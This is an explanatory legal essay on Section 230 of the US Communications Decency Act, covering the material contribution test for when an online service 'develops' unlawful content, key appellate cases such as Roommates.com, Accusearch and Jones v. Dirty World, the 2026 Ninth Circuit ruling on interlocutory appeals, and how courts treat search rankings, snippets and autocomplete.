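# The "development" test in Section 230 and whether neutral algorithms create content

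## What Section 230 says and the three conditions it sets

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law passed in 1996, protects websites, apps, search engines and other online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. If a Facebook user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but in most cases cannot sue Facebook. The protection covers only other people's material. A service that helped create or develop the harmful content is liable for it like anyone else, and many lawsuits have been about how large the service's part must be. This question has become harder as services have started using software to rank, summarise and recommend material. More recently, they have also used language models, AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting its next piece.

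Section 230 grew out of a problem with defamation, the legal claim for a false statement that damages someone's reputation. American courts had long held publishers, such as newspapers, liable for what they print, but distributors, such as bookshops, liable only if they knew or had reason to know that they were selling something defamatory. In 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York trial court had to decide how to classify an early online service. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had sued Prodigy over bulletin board posts that accused the firm of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher, largely because it screened its boards and removed offensive messages. In an earlier case, a court had treated CompuServe, a rival that screened nothing, as a distributor.

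So a service that took down some bad posts became liable for the ones it missed, which made it safer to take down none. But FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that even a company that took down nothing could face liability for any post someone had complained about. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the bill that became Section 230.

### The text

Section 230's heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, describes only half of the law. Subsection (c)(2) protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Defendants rely much more often on subsection (c)(1), which is a single sentence. It forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider".

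Congress defined both technical terms. Under (f)(2), an interactive computer service ("service" for short) is any "information service, system, or access software provider" that lets multiple users reach a computer server. Under (f)(3), an information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information that travels over the Internet. Because of the words "in part", a post can have more than one content provider, and a service that is one of them is not immune just because someone else is also responsible for the post.

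Subsection (f)(4) defines an access software provider as someone who supplies software or tools that do at least one of the following: "filter, screen, allow, or disallow" content; "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content"; or transmit, display, search, organize or translate it, among other operations. Congress plainly expected in 1996 that protected services would select and rearrange what people see, and lawyers now cite the list, especially "digest", to argue that Section 230 covers AI-written text. But the list belongs to the definition of a service. A company can do everything on it and still face the separate question, under (f)(3), of who created or developed the particular words in dispute.

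### The three conditions

The Ninth Circuit, the federal court of appeals for California and the other western states, gave a much-quoted breakdown of (c)(1) in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009). Its rulings bind the federal trial courts in those states. The protection applies only if three conditions all hold: the defendant is "a provider or user of an interactive computer service", the plaintiff is trying to treat the defendant "as a publisher or speaker", and the material is "information provided by another information content provider". The court phrased the second condition in terms of state-law claims because Barnes had brought no others, and it noted in a footnote that the protection also covers federal claims.

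Appeals courts have made most of the case law on Section 230. The Supreme Court agreed in 2022 to hear a Section 230 case but resolved it without interpreting the statute, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations* (Holmes, 2023).

Suppose a user of a town's online message board falsely posts that a local dentist reuses needles. Patients leave, and the dentist sues the company that runs the board.

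The company meets the first condition because it provides a service: many people use the board through its server. Holmes lists Craigslist, Facebook, Yahoo, Zoom, search engines and broadband companies among the businesses that courts have treated as service providers. A printed newspaper that ran the same accusation would not meet this condition and would have to defend itself under ordinary defamation law.

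The dentist's claim meets the second condition, publisher treatment, because a defamation plaintiff has to prove that the defendant published the false statement. Suppose she had also written to the company to explain that the post was false, and the company had left it up for months. That would have counted heavily against a bookshop, but it makes no difference for the board because of *Zeran v. America Online*, decided in 1997 by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit (Virginia and nearby states).

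Someone posted messages on America Online advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts. Zeran argued that once he had warned the company, it was at least a distributor that knew about the messages, and so could be liable. The court held that Section 230 protects distributors too, and that it bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish, remove, delay or change material.

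Most courts have followed *Zeran*, but it has serious critics. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2020 that *Zeran* reads the statute more broadly than its natural meaning, partly because *Stratton Oakmont* had distinguished publishers from distributors and Congress then used only the word "publisher". In 2022 the Fourth Circuit itself narrowed *Zeran*'s reading in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, holding that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if it depends on the content being improper. The court let claims under a credit-reporting law go ahead because they did not depend on that. Holmes found several courts outside the Fourth Circuit that had declined to follow *Henderson*.

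Renaming the claim would not help the dentist either. Cecilia Barnes tried that against Yahoo after her former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on the site, with nude photographs and her work contact details. Strange men began calling and visiting her office. For months, Yahoo ignored her requests to remove the profiles. Then its director of communications phoned her and promised to walk her paperwork over to the right department, but Yahoo again did nothing.

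Barnes first claimed that Yahoo was negligent because it had undertaken to remove the profiles and had done so carelessly. The court asked whether the duty she relied on "derives from the defendant's status or conduct as a publisher or speaker". It held that the duty did, because Yahoo had undertaken to remove content, and removing content is something publishers do. The judges cited a 1952 California case about a bar owner who was slow to remove graffiti from the bathroom wall that gave a woman's telephone number with an insulting caption. A jury could have held that owner liable for publishing the graffiti, so the judges reasoned that Yahoo's delay was also publishing conduct.

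Her other claim survived because it rested on the promise itself, and a duty to keep a promise also applies to people who publish nothing. If the board's manager had promised the dentist that the post would be deleted, and she had relied on that and taken no other action, she might have a similar claim. Claims about a product's design can also fall outside the second condition. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the plaintiffs were suing Snap as the maker of a defective product.

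The company also meets the third condition, because a user wrote the post, which makes it third-party content. If an employee had written it under a false name, the company would lose the protection. The company would also lose the protection if it helped develop the post, which courts generally take to mean contributing materially to whatever makes the post unlawful.

This last condition applies item by item. Suppose the company also runs a weekly news column, written by its staff, with reader comments underneath. The company is a protected service for the comments and an unprotected content provider for the column. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recognised in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) that one website can hold both roles. In 2020 a federal court in California decided a dispute over Facebook's labelling of accounts as Russian state media without applying Section 230, presumably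 because the label was Facebook's own statement. Whether Section 230 protects Facebook therefore depends on which words the plaintiff is suing over.

Under subsection (e), Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, certain sex-trafficking claims and prosecutions, or any state law consistent with it.

### When a court decides, and *California v. Meta*

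Services want the Section 230 question settled at the start, by a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before either side has gathered evidence. The judge takes the facts in the plaintiff's complaint as true and decides whether the law would allow a claim on those facts. Yahoo told the court that it would strongly dispute Barnes's account if her case went on, but that it had to accept her account for the purposes of its motion.

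If the motion fails, the case goes on to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and then perhaps to a trial. That is expensive, which is why services care so much about the motion. A judge who refuses to dismiss has decided only that the plaintiff's allegations, if true, could get past Section 230, not that the service did anything wrong.

The Ninth Circuit's first opinion in *Barnes*, issued in May 2009, cast doubt on whether defendants could raise Section 230 in a motion to dismiss. It described Section 230 as an affirmative defence, which a defendant normally raises in its formal answer to the complaint, and added that such a defence "does not by itself justify dismissal". Yahoo and several outside groups objected, and in June the court deleted that whole part of the opinion. Sager, Johnson and colleagues (2009) explain the change in *9th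 Circuit Panel Modifies Yahoo! Decision On Section 230*. Judges continued to dismiss cases under Section 230 at the outset.

The Ninth Circuit took another seventeen years to answer a different procedural question, whether a service that loses its motion can appeal immediately or has to wait until the case is over. It did so on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). State attorneys general, school districts and individuals had brought thousands of suits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in young people and fail to protect them. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed without asking for the judge's permission, and TikTok joined it.

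A party can normally appeal only once, after final judgment. Meta relied on a narrow exception for orders that settle an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not usefully review later. Its argument depended on the difference between two things that lawyers call immunity. An immunity from suit is a right not to go through the case. Government officials sometimes have this right, which is lost if a court wrongly holds a trial. A defence to liability is a reason the defendant should win, and an appeals court can still enforce it after a trial.

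The three judges unanimously held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, and dismissed the appeals. Meta had pointed to subsection (e)(3): "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state or local law. Meta argued that if the second phrase already protects services from liability, the first must protect them from being sued. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the court that "cause of action" might cover suits for court orders rather than money, that "liability" might cover penalties from state agencies, and that Congress sometimes repeats itself to be safe. She added that when Congress wants to grant immunity from suit, it does so in plain words, as it has in other statutes. The court admitted that it had used the word "immunity" "somewhat loosely" over the years, but it had never decided this point. The only appeals court that had, the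 Tenth Circuit in 2016, reached the same result.

The panel gave two further reasons. Gonzalez Rogers had said she might revisit the Section 230 question later, so her order was not conclusive. The question is also not separate from the merits, since a court has to examine the allegations behind each claim to see whether that claim treats the service as a publisher. The panel did not decide whether Section 230 protects Meta from these claims.

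The change is limited. A service can still win on a motion to dismiss. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld such a dismissal of a Canadian news site's claim against Meta, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. A service that loses the motion must now defend the case to the end before it can appeal, unless the trial judge and the appeals court agree to an early appeal. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief on the plaintiffs' side, welcomed the change in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

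Cope (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Cope argues that the panel made half of (e)(3) redundant and passed over a sentence in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), where a larger panel of the same court wrote that Section 230 protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Meta can afford such battles but a small forum may not be able to, and Cope expects small services to delete lawful posts at the first legal threat.

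Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* makes the same complaint and adds a historical one. The panel had treated the "cause of action" sentence as a minor late change to the bill, but Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, says the negotiators added it deliberately to prevent litigation. The article also cites *Nemet v. ConsumerAffairs*, in which the Fourth Circuit wrote that courts should resolve the defence as early as possible because it protects against the burden of litigation.

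The panel has the stronger argument on precedent. Even Techdirt concedes that none of the earlier cases decided whether a service can appeal a denial immediately, and courts are not bound by their earlier assumptions. The textual argument is closer, though (e)(3) mentions only state and local law, so it is hard to see how it could give a service immunity from a federal claim. The critics' strongest argument is the cost of litigation. Roommates.com lost its Section 230 defence on part of the case in 2008, then litigated for another four years and won anyway.

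## What it means to help develop unlawful content

A user typed the false post about the dentist's needles, but the company that runs the board supplied the text box, filed the post under a heading and showed it to everyone who visited. In ordinary English, the company helped to develop the post. If judges read "develop" that way, every website would be an information content provider for everything on it, and Section 230 would protect nobody.

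A very narrow reading also fails. If "development" covered only material that the service itself originated, it would mean the same as "creation", the word next to it in subsection (f)(3), and the words "or development" would be redundant.

Most federal appeals courts that have faced the problem use a middle reading, the material contribution test, which comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Chief Judge Alex Kozinski's opinion for eight of the eleven judges held that a service develops content by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness". A service that makes a post tidier or easier to find does not develop it in the legal sense unless it adds to what makes the post unlawful.

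### Three features of one website

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. Two fair housing groups sued the company under the federal Fair Housing Act, which forbids statements about a rental that indicate a preference based on, among other things, sex or having children. They also sued under California law, which covers sexual orientation as well. The judges considered each feature of the site separately.

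In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit began with the site's registration form. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children to the household before they could search or post. The company wrote both the questions and the available answers. Someone offering a room had to use a menu to indicate whether "Straight male(s)", "Gay male(s)", "Straight female(s)" or "Lesbian(s)" lived there, and the site displayed the choice on a profile page.

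The company had written the questions, so they were its own content and Section 230 did not cover them. The answers were harder to classify, because subscribers chose them. The majority agreed that the subscribers were content providers but held that the company was one too, because it had required subscribers to answer before they could join and had limited their choices to answers that the groups said the housing laws prohibited. Kozinski compared the company to a broker who tells clients to reveal whether they are Jewish or find another broker. The company objected that subscribers took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pressing the last button before a film appears does not make a cinema projectionist its sole producer.

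The search and e-mail systems used those answers to decide which listings each subscriber would see. A man who had registered as gay got no e-mail about a room whose owner excluded gay men. Parents got no notice of homes that excluded children. The groups argued that hiding a listing for such a reason is illegal, just as it would be illegal for a broker to refuse to show a client a street because the client had children. The company had chosen the criteria and forced subscribers to supply the data, so it lost its protection for these systems as well. The court distinguished ordinary search engines, which do not use unlawful criteria to limit results.

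Roommates.com also gave subscribers an empty box, headed "Additional Comments", and suggested that they write a paragraph or two about themselves and the roommate they wanted. Some asked for white men, and one was not looking for "black muslims". These comments were cruder than anything in the menus, and the company in effect sold access to them by showing them only to paying subscribers. Section 230 still protected the company because it published the comments as written, had not told anyone what to say, and could not have sorted the unlawful comments from the lawful ones without reading them all.

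The groups argued that the earlier questions had encouraged people to write discriminatory comments in the box. The court thought this encouragement was extremely weak, if it existed at all. It added that judges must resolve doubtful cases in the service's favour, because websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from claims that they had promoted or tacitly approved what their users did.

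### The missing "not"

In the best known of the majority's hypothetical examples, a user submits a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork". An editor who corrects the spelling, removes an obscenity or trims the length keeps Section 230 protection even if the message is unlawful, provided the edits are unrelated to what makes it unlawful. An editor who deletes the word "not" loses that protection, because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel. The size of the edit is irrelevant, since deleting even one word can make a message unlawful.

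Another example was a dating site that requires users to enter their sex, race, religion and marital status through menus, and lets them search by the same categories. These features work much like those of Roommates.com, but Section 230 protects the dating site because people may lawfully choose a date on those grounds. The site is still protected if a user fills in the menus with lies about someone else.

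In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), the actress Christianne Carafano sued a dating site over a fake profile created by a prankster, and lost. The profile included her home address and suggested that she was looking for an unconventional liaison. The site had asked users more than fifty multiple-choice questions, but none of them prompted anyone to impersonate an actress. In its 2008 Roommates.com decision, the Ninth Circuit kept the result in *Carafano* but withdrew the reasoning that no profile has any content until a user creates it, under which Roommates.com would have won.

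Whether a feature amounts to development depends on which law the plaintiff invokes, so a judge cannot tell from the feature alone. The same menu may be development on a housing site but not on a dating site.

Judge Margaret McKeown, who dissented in part with two colleagues, objected that the test depends on whether content is unlawful, a distinction she did not find in the statute. She wrote that questions about gender and location are both short prompts with menus, so Section 230 should treat them the same way. She also complained that the majority had merged immunity with liability, since a judge would have to consider whether the company had broken the housing laws to decide whether anyone could sue it for breaking them. And she thought the test would reach the search engines that the majority meant to spare, because Google surely contributes too when someone searches for a single, Christian,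 female roommate and it displays matching listings.

Kozinski answered the second complaint in a footnote, saying that the judge looks only at what the plaintiff alleges and does not need to find that anything illegal happened. That is a fair answer, but it means a website can lose its protection for contributing to conduct that turns out to be legal. Roommates.com had already lost its protection when the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing laws do not govern how people choose roommates.

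McKeown's alternative also has problems. She defined development as gradual growth through progressive changes, but left unclear what a website could do that would fit this definition without also being creation. Her best textual point was that subsection (f)(4) describes access software providers as offering tools that "filter", "search" and "organize" content, and Roommates.com did all of those things with its subscribers' answers. But the majority objected to the criteria the company had built into its filter, which the law allegedly forbids, and not to filtering as such.

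### Selling telephone records

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc* (2009), the Tenth Circuit considered whether a company could develop information that already existed. From 2003 to 2006, Accusearch ran a website, Abika.com, that sold records of other people's telephone calls. When a customer paid for a search, Accusearch passed the order to an outside researcher and then relayed the results. Federal law forbids telephone companies to disclose such records without the customer's consent, with a few exceptions, so the researchers could hardly get them except by fraud or theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Accusearch for an unfair trade practice, and the trial court ordered the company to give up nearly $200,000 in profits.

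Accusearch argued that it had developed nothing because the records came from the telephone companies. Judge Harris Hartz traced "develop" to an Old French word for unwrapping. He reasoned that Accusearch developed confidential records by exposing them, just as a photographer develops film by bringing out an image that is already there.

This meaning is broad enough to cover a great many websites, so Hartz limited the definition through another of its words, "responsible". He noted that we would not ordinarily call the builder of a highway responsible for a bank robber who escapes along it. A service is responsible for offensive content, he wrote, only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive about the content". Accusearch had solicited orders for confidential records and paid researchers to get them, knowing that they used illegal means.

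Accusearch pointed out that the same court had once protected America Online, which had also solicited the information it published. America Online had bought stock quotations from a vendor, and some were wrong. Judge Hartz replied that America Online had solicited quotations, not mistakes, and had even asked the vendor to correct the mistakes. He added that the result would have been different if America Online had solicited something unlawful in itself, such as child pornography.

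In *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, Judge Tymkovich (2009) agreed that Accusearch should lose but called the Tenth Circuit majority's reading of "responsible" and "development" an unnecessary extension. He would have held that the FTC was suing over the company's conduct, not the content of any information. He also worried that, under the majority's approach, two companies could publish the same records and only the one that had acted in bad faith would count as their developer.

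### The gossip site

The Sixth Circuit faced much harder facts in *Jones v. Dirty World Entertainment Recordings LLC* (2014). TheDirty.com invited anonymous users to submit "dirt" about anyone. Founder Nik Richie and his staff chose 150 to 200 of the thousands of submissions they received each day, deleted such things as nudity, threats and racial slurs, and published what remained. Richie usually added a one-line joke in bold type, signed with his name.

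In 2009, users posted that Sarah Jones, a Kentucky schoolteacher and cheerleader for the Cincinnati Bengals, had slept with every other player on the team and probably had two sexually transmitted diseases. Under one of the posts, Richie asked why all high school teachers were "freaks in the sack". Jones sent him more than 27 e-mails asking him to take the posts down, and he refused. A jury awarded her $338,000.

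The trial judge had let the case reach the jury on the theory that a site owner becomes a developer by intentionally encouraging unlawful posts and by adding comments that ratify or adopt them. The appeals court rejected both parts of this theory and ordered judgment for Richie and his company. It adopted the material contribution test, in wording that other courts now quote more often than the original. The test separates the things a publisher has to do to display unlawful content from "responsibility for what makes the displayed content illegal or actionable". The Ninth Circuit itself used this wording in *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016).

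The court had a practical reason for refusing to ask whether a site encouraged a post. Many useful sites invite complaints of fraud, bad reviews or reports of bed bugs, and their owners often comment on the posts or compile them into reports. All of these sites encourage content that somebody will want to sue over. The court also rejected the adoption theory, which Techdirt's *Phew* quotes it as saying "abuses the concept of responsibility". If the post about Jones was defamatory, it was already defamatory before Richie joked about it, so his joke could not have made it defamatory. Richie would still have been liable for his own words if they had been unlawful in themselves.

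Before this ruling, at least one judge had taken the encouragement theory seriously against the same site. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Denies Section 230 Immunity to for User Posts* (2013) describes *Hare v. Richie*, a 2012 case in which a federal court in Maryland refused to dismiss a claim and allowed discovery on whether Richie had designed the site as "a portal for defamatory material". The law firm was supporting TheDirty in the appeal.

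In *Huon v. Denton* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, did not decide whether a site helps develop defamatory comments by encouraging them. Meanith Huon, a lawyer, sued the media company Gawker over comments beneath an article on its site Jezebel. He alleged that Gawker had encouraged defamatory comments and that its employees had written some of them. The second allegation was enough for the claim to proceed, because any comment an employee wrote was Gawker's own.

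### The questions a court asks

Judges seldom set the test out in steps, but the decisions follow roughly this order. The examples come from the dentist's case.

1. Which item is the plaintiff suing over, and what makes it unlawful? Here the item is the post about the needles, and the unlawful part is the false accusation.
2. Did the service write the item itself? If so, it has no protection and the inquiry ends.
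3. If someone else wrote it, what did the service do apart from publishing it? Judges look for things like a compulsory answer, a payment, a rewrite or a request for something specific.
4. Did that act add to the unlawful part? A form that asks for the dentist's name and address does not make the accusation false. A form that accepts no review until the writer has picked a disease caught at the surgery might well add to it.
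5. Is the connection direct? If the plaintiff can make it only by implication, the service keeps its protection.

Courts apply the development test to each feature separately, as in *Roommates.com*. On a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff who plausibly alleges that the defendant paid for or rewrote the unlawful content will usually overcome a Section 230 defense at that stage.

### Whether asking is enough

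The courts disagree most about services that ask for unlawful material but neither require it nor pay for it. The 2008 Ninth Circuit majority told website operators they would be immune if they did not encourage illegal content or design their sites to require it, which suggests that encouraging it could end their immunity. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, the ruling means that a site that expressly asks people for defamatory information about others becomes a content provider of what they send.

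The example came from an earlier stage of the same case, *Fair Housing Council, et al v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2007), in which a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit imagined a website at www.harrassthem.com with the slogan "Don't Get Mad, Get Even". The site would charge people to post an enemy's address, bank details and drinking habits, and would explicitly allow rumour and fabrication. The panel thought the operator might well be responsible for the posts. But when the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, it barred courts in the circuit from citing the panel's opinion as precedent, except for any part the larger panel adopted.

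*Jones* supports the opposite conclusion. The Sixth Circuit read *Roommates.com* as a case about a site that required users to post unlawful content and *Accusearch* as a case about a site that paid for it, and it protected a site whose whole business was inviting people to submit gossip.

Much of the conflict disappears if one looks at what each service asked for. Ordering a stranger's confidential telephone records is asking for something unlawful, and a landlord's form that asks whether a tenant must be childless comes close to that. Gossip is different because it may be true, and a statement must be false to be defamatory. TheDirty's form asked for "who, what, when, where, why", not for lies. Hartz drew the same distinction between quotations and mistakes in quotations, and it explains why Accusearch lost and Richie won.

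The circuits may disagree about harrassthem.com, where the operator tells people that lies are welcome. Under the Tenth Circuit's wording, that operator has specifically encouraged what is wrong with the posts and should lose. The Sixth Circuit refused to use encouragement as the test, saying it is harder to define than material contribution, so the same operator might win there. EPIC (2024), the privacy group, notes that few companies design a service to elicit illegal content, and concludes that the main holding of *Roommates.com* has limited reach.

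### How much is material

No court has specified how large a contribution must be. The Ninth Circuit called the connection in *Roommates.com* "direct and palpable", and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, requires a service to have contributed "directly" as well as materially. Ordinary commercial involvement is not enough. In *Gibralter v. DMS Flowers* (2025), the plaintiffs sued Teleflora, which runs online shops for florists, over content on one of those shops. A federal court in California dismissed their state-law claims, finding that they had shown at most that Teleflora controlled, supervised, monitored and profited from the content.

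Defamation is an especially difficult case, as McKeown noticed, because a false statement harms nobody until someone publishes it. In one sense, then, every host contributes materially to the wrong. *Jones* deals with this by not counting the steps necessary to display the content. But the Ninth Circuit's own 2008 opinion does not quite fit that answer. It discussed *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which the editor of an e-mail newsletter had published a tip that falsely accused someone of holding stolen art. The court said the editor was protected if the tipster had sent the message for publication. But if the editor did not believe it had been sent for that purpose, he had contributed materially to its "allegedly unlawful dissemination", although he had only published it. This exception is awkward for any service that gathers material nobody submitted to it.

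A recent example of a low threshold is the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). EZ Lynk sells a device that plugs into a car and, together with a phone app and online storage, lets drivers install other companies' software to reprogram the engine. Many of these programs disable the car's emissions controls, and drivers call them "delete tunes". The government sued EZ Lynk for selling an illegal defeat device, and the trial judge dismissed the case because EZ Lynk had not created any delete tunes.

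The appeals court reinstated the case against EZ Lynk. According to the complaint, the company worked with two makers of delete tunes before it launched the product, and it ran a Facebook group with one of them where drivers got help installing the tunes. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that EZ Lynk had recruited both tune makers and worked with them to make their tunes run on its system. They relied on *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), in which the same court denied protection to an advertising network that had recruited and paid operators of fake news sites and advised them on editing their pages.

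Eric Goldman, a Santa Clara University law professor who has followed Section 230 cases for two decades, objects to the ruling. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, he writes that every app store gives developers technical specifications and checks that their apps work, so the court's reasoning could expose all app stores to suits over illegal apps. He suspects that the judges were reacting to the defeat devices and did not mean to go so far. McBrien (2025), writing for EPIC in *Sanity Prevails*, welcomed the decision and called EZ Lynk's defence one of the technology industry's most egregious recent attempts to stretch Section 230.

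Goldman's criticism is strong on compatibility. A delete tune is illegal because it disables emissions controls, and helping it run on a device looks more like helping to display it than like making it illegal. The allegation that EZ Lynk sought out companies because they made delete tunes is more serious, but it is a form of encouragement. The Second Circuit quoted the Sixth Circuit's distinction by way of *Kimzey*, then applied the Tenth Circuit's phrase about specific encouragement, without mentioning that *Jones* had refused to count encouragement when it drew that distinction. The ruling is also provisional, because the judges assumed without deciding that software counts as "information" under Section 230 and noted that discovery might refute the government's account.

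### Services that "shape" content

Some courts now say that a service loses its protection when it "contributes to" content or "shapes" it. The Second Circuit did not use the word in its Section 230 analysis in *EZ Lynk*, but two other 2025 rulings did. In *Chabot v. Frazier*, a Texas appeals court used it in a footnote. Chabot had republished a news article online under a headline saying Fred Frazier, a state representative, had been dishonourably discharged from the Dallas police. According to Frazier, Chabot did so after learning that the article contained mistakes and after the broadcaster had corrected it. In *Riganian v. LiveRamp*, a federal court in California used the word about a company that allegedly compiled detailed profiles of people and sold them.

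Goldman calls the shaping exception nonsensical and illogical. His objection is sound if "shaping" has its ordinary meaning. An editor who trims a post for length or removes an obscenity has shaped it, yet the Ninth Circuit named both as examples of protected editing. Richie won his case even though he shaped TheDirty every day by choosing fewer than one submission in ten.

The two courts did not need the word "development". If LiveRamp assembled the profiles itself, as alleged, it has a weak claim that someone else provided them. If Chabot wrote the headline, it was his own statement. He would have a much better defence for republishing the article unchanged, even though he knew of the mistakes, because under *Zeran* knowledge does not remove Section 230 protection. A court that asks only whether he shaped the content cannot distinguish the headline from the article.

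## Search results, snippets and suggested searches: Obado v. Magedson

Nik Richie and his staff chose TheDirty's posts by hand. A search engine uses software to choose which web pages to list for each query, and in what order. Beside each link, it usually shows a snippet, a line or two of text copied from the page. It may also suggest complete searches while the user is still typing (autocomplete). If any of these acts counted as developing the pages, a search company could be liable for every defamatory page its software found.

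In *Roommates.com*, the Ninth Circuit had distinguished ordinary search engines from the site's housing filter because search engines "do not use unlawful criteria to limit the scope of searches" (quoted by EFF, the digital-rights group). No search engine was a party to the case, so the judges were predicting how a case involving one would come out. When Judge Danielle Forrest (2025) described the passage for the same court seventeen years later, in *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc*, she used the word "predicted".

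On 31 July 2014, Joel Pisano, a federal trial judge in New Jersey, applied the passage to real search engines in *Obado v. Magedson et al*. The plaintiff made almost every argument that has been tried against search companies.

### The posts and the lawsuit

On 9 October 2012, an anonymous blogger using the alias "Mama Duka" posted comments about Dennis Obado on Ripoff Report, a consumer complaints site. Diop Kamau, who also used the name Don Jackson, posted more about him there and on several other sites. Obado considered the posts defamatory. Representing himself, he sued nearly twenty defendants for $500 million and a court order.

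Obado served court papers on eight of the defendants. Google and Yahoo ran search engines, and Xcentric Ventures ran Ripoff Report. The others were Intelius, which sells background searches on people; the directory companies Switchboard and Whitepages, counted as one defendant; the web host Softlayer; the domain-name seller eNom; and the data company Neustar. Obado had not served either author, so the court never considered whether the posts were true.

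Obado's 93-page complaint had seventeen counts, including defamation, infliction of emotional distress, invasion of privacy, consumer fraud and age discrimination. Pisano dismissed them all because he found that each treated the defendants as publishers of someone else's words, and he did not let Obado amend them again. He read even the federal age discrimination count as a complaint that Intelius had failed to edit.

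None of the eight had written the posts, so Obado attacked what they had done with them.

Obado alleged that the search companies sorted their results in a "disparate, and discriminatory manner" that favoured the hostile posts. Judge Pisano answered that choosing how to display results is an editorial function, which Section 230 protects even if a company manipulates the results deliberately. He cited an earlier case against Xcentric over web code that allegedly made certain reviews rank highly on Google. The judge in that case wrote that "[i]ncreasing the visibility of a statement is not tantamount to altering its message." Pisano added that an algorithm determines search results, and that none of the companies had used "any sort of unlawful criteria" to limit searches.

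Obado also complained that the first page of results left out his rebuttal, so readers would take the posts as fact. This argument failed for the same reason, since deciding what to leave out is also an editorial function.

Pisano next considered the images that appeared with Obado's name, and search terms such as "Dennis Obado and criminal" and "Dennis Obado's workers compensation case". He wrote that the images came from other people's websites and that an algorithm using "neutral and objective criteria" had captured them. He thought the companies were protected even if the software had generated the search terms as suggestions. He relied on a Wisconsin case, *Stayart v. Google*, for the view that a suggestion shows only that other websites and users have connected the person with the term.

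Finally, Obado said that the companies had breached their own terms of use and privacy policies by refusing to take the material down. On this point Pisano had binding precedent from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. Judge Max Rosenn wrote that court's first Section 230 opinion in *John Green v. America Online (AOL)* (2003). According to EFF, two other AOL users had sent Green defamatory messages through a chat room, along with a virus-like program called a "punter". The court held that Section 230 bars claims over a service's "monitoring, screening, and deletion of content from its network", and that even the program was third-party "information". The Second Circuit left the latter question open for car software in *EZ Lynk*.

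Some of the companies had e-mailed Obado to say they would investigate, which Obado argued was an enforceable promise. Pisano contrasted the e-mails with Yahoo's promise to Cecilia Barnes and held that an offer to look into a complaint is not a promise to delete anything.

### What an unlawful criterion would be

The phrase "unlawful criteria" had an exact meaning in *Roommates.com* because housing law restricts the grounds for filtering homes. Defamation law makes people liable for publishing false and damaging statements, but it does not restrict the criteria they use to choose or arrange statements.

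Suppose an engineer with a grudge wrote a rule that put the most damaging page about Obado at the top of every search for his name. The rule would lead many more people to read Mama Duka's post, but it would not make the post any more false, and its falsity is what would make it unlawful.

A plaintiff could reply that spreading a libel is part of the wrong, and that a list needs some order but not this particular one. But this reasoning would turn every decision about prominence into development. A message board would become the developer of any post it pinned to the top of a page. So in an ordinary defamation case it is hard to think of a ranking rule that would fail Pisano's test. The test matters more where a statute regulates who may see what, as housing law does.

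The nearest real example is *Moving and Storage, Inc. v. Panayotov*, which a federal court in Massachusetts decided four months before *Obado*. According to Goldman's *Catching Up on Section 230 Cases From the Past 18 Months*, the defendants ran a moving company and a website that reviewed moving companies. They allegedly deleted good reviews of their rivals and bad reviews of their own firm, while telling readers that the site's data were accurate. The judge let the case proceed, finding a substantial basis for treating the defendants as developers of the misinformation.

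Goldman calls this a bad ruling that conflicts with many others, including *Obado*. He is right to criticize the judge's reasoning, which relied partly on how the site presented or withheld reviews, because every publisher chooses what to present and withhold. The result is easier to defend, because the defendants had promised accuracy and the deletions allegedly made that promise false. A claim based on that promise would concern the defendants' own speech, so the court would not need to ask who developed the reviews. The parties settled that October, so no appeals court considered the question.

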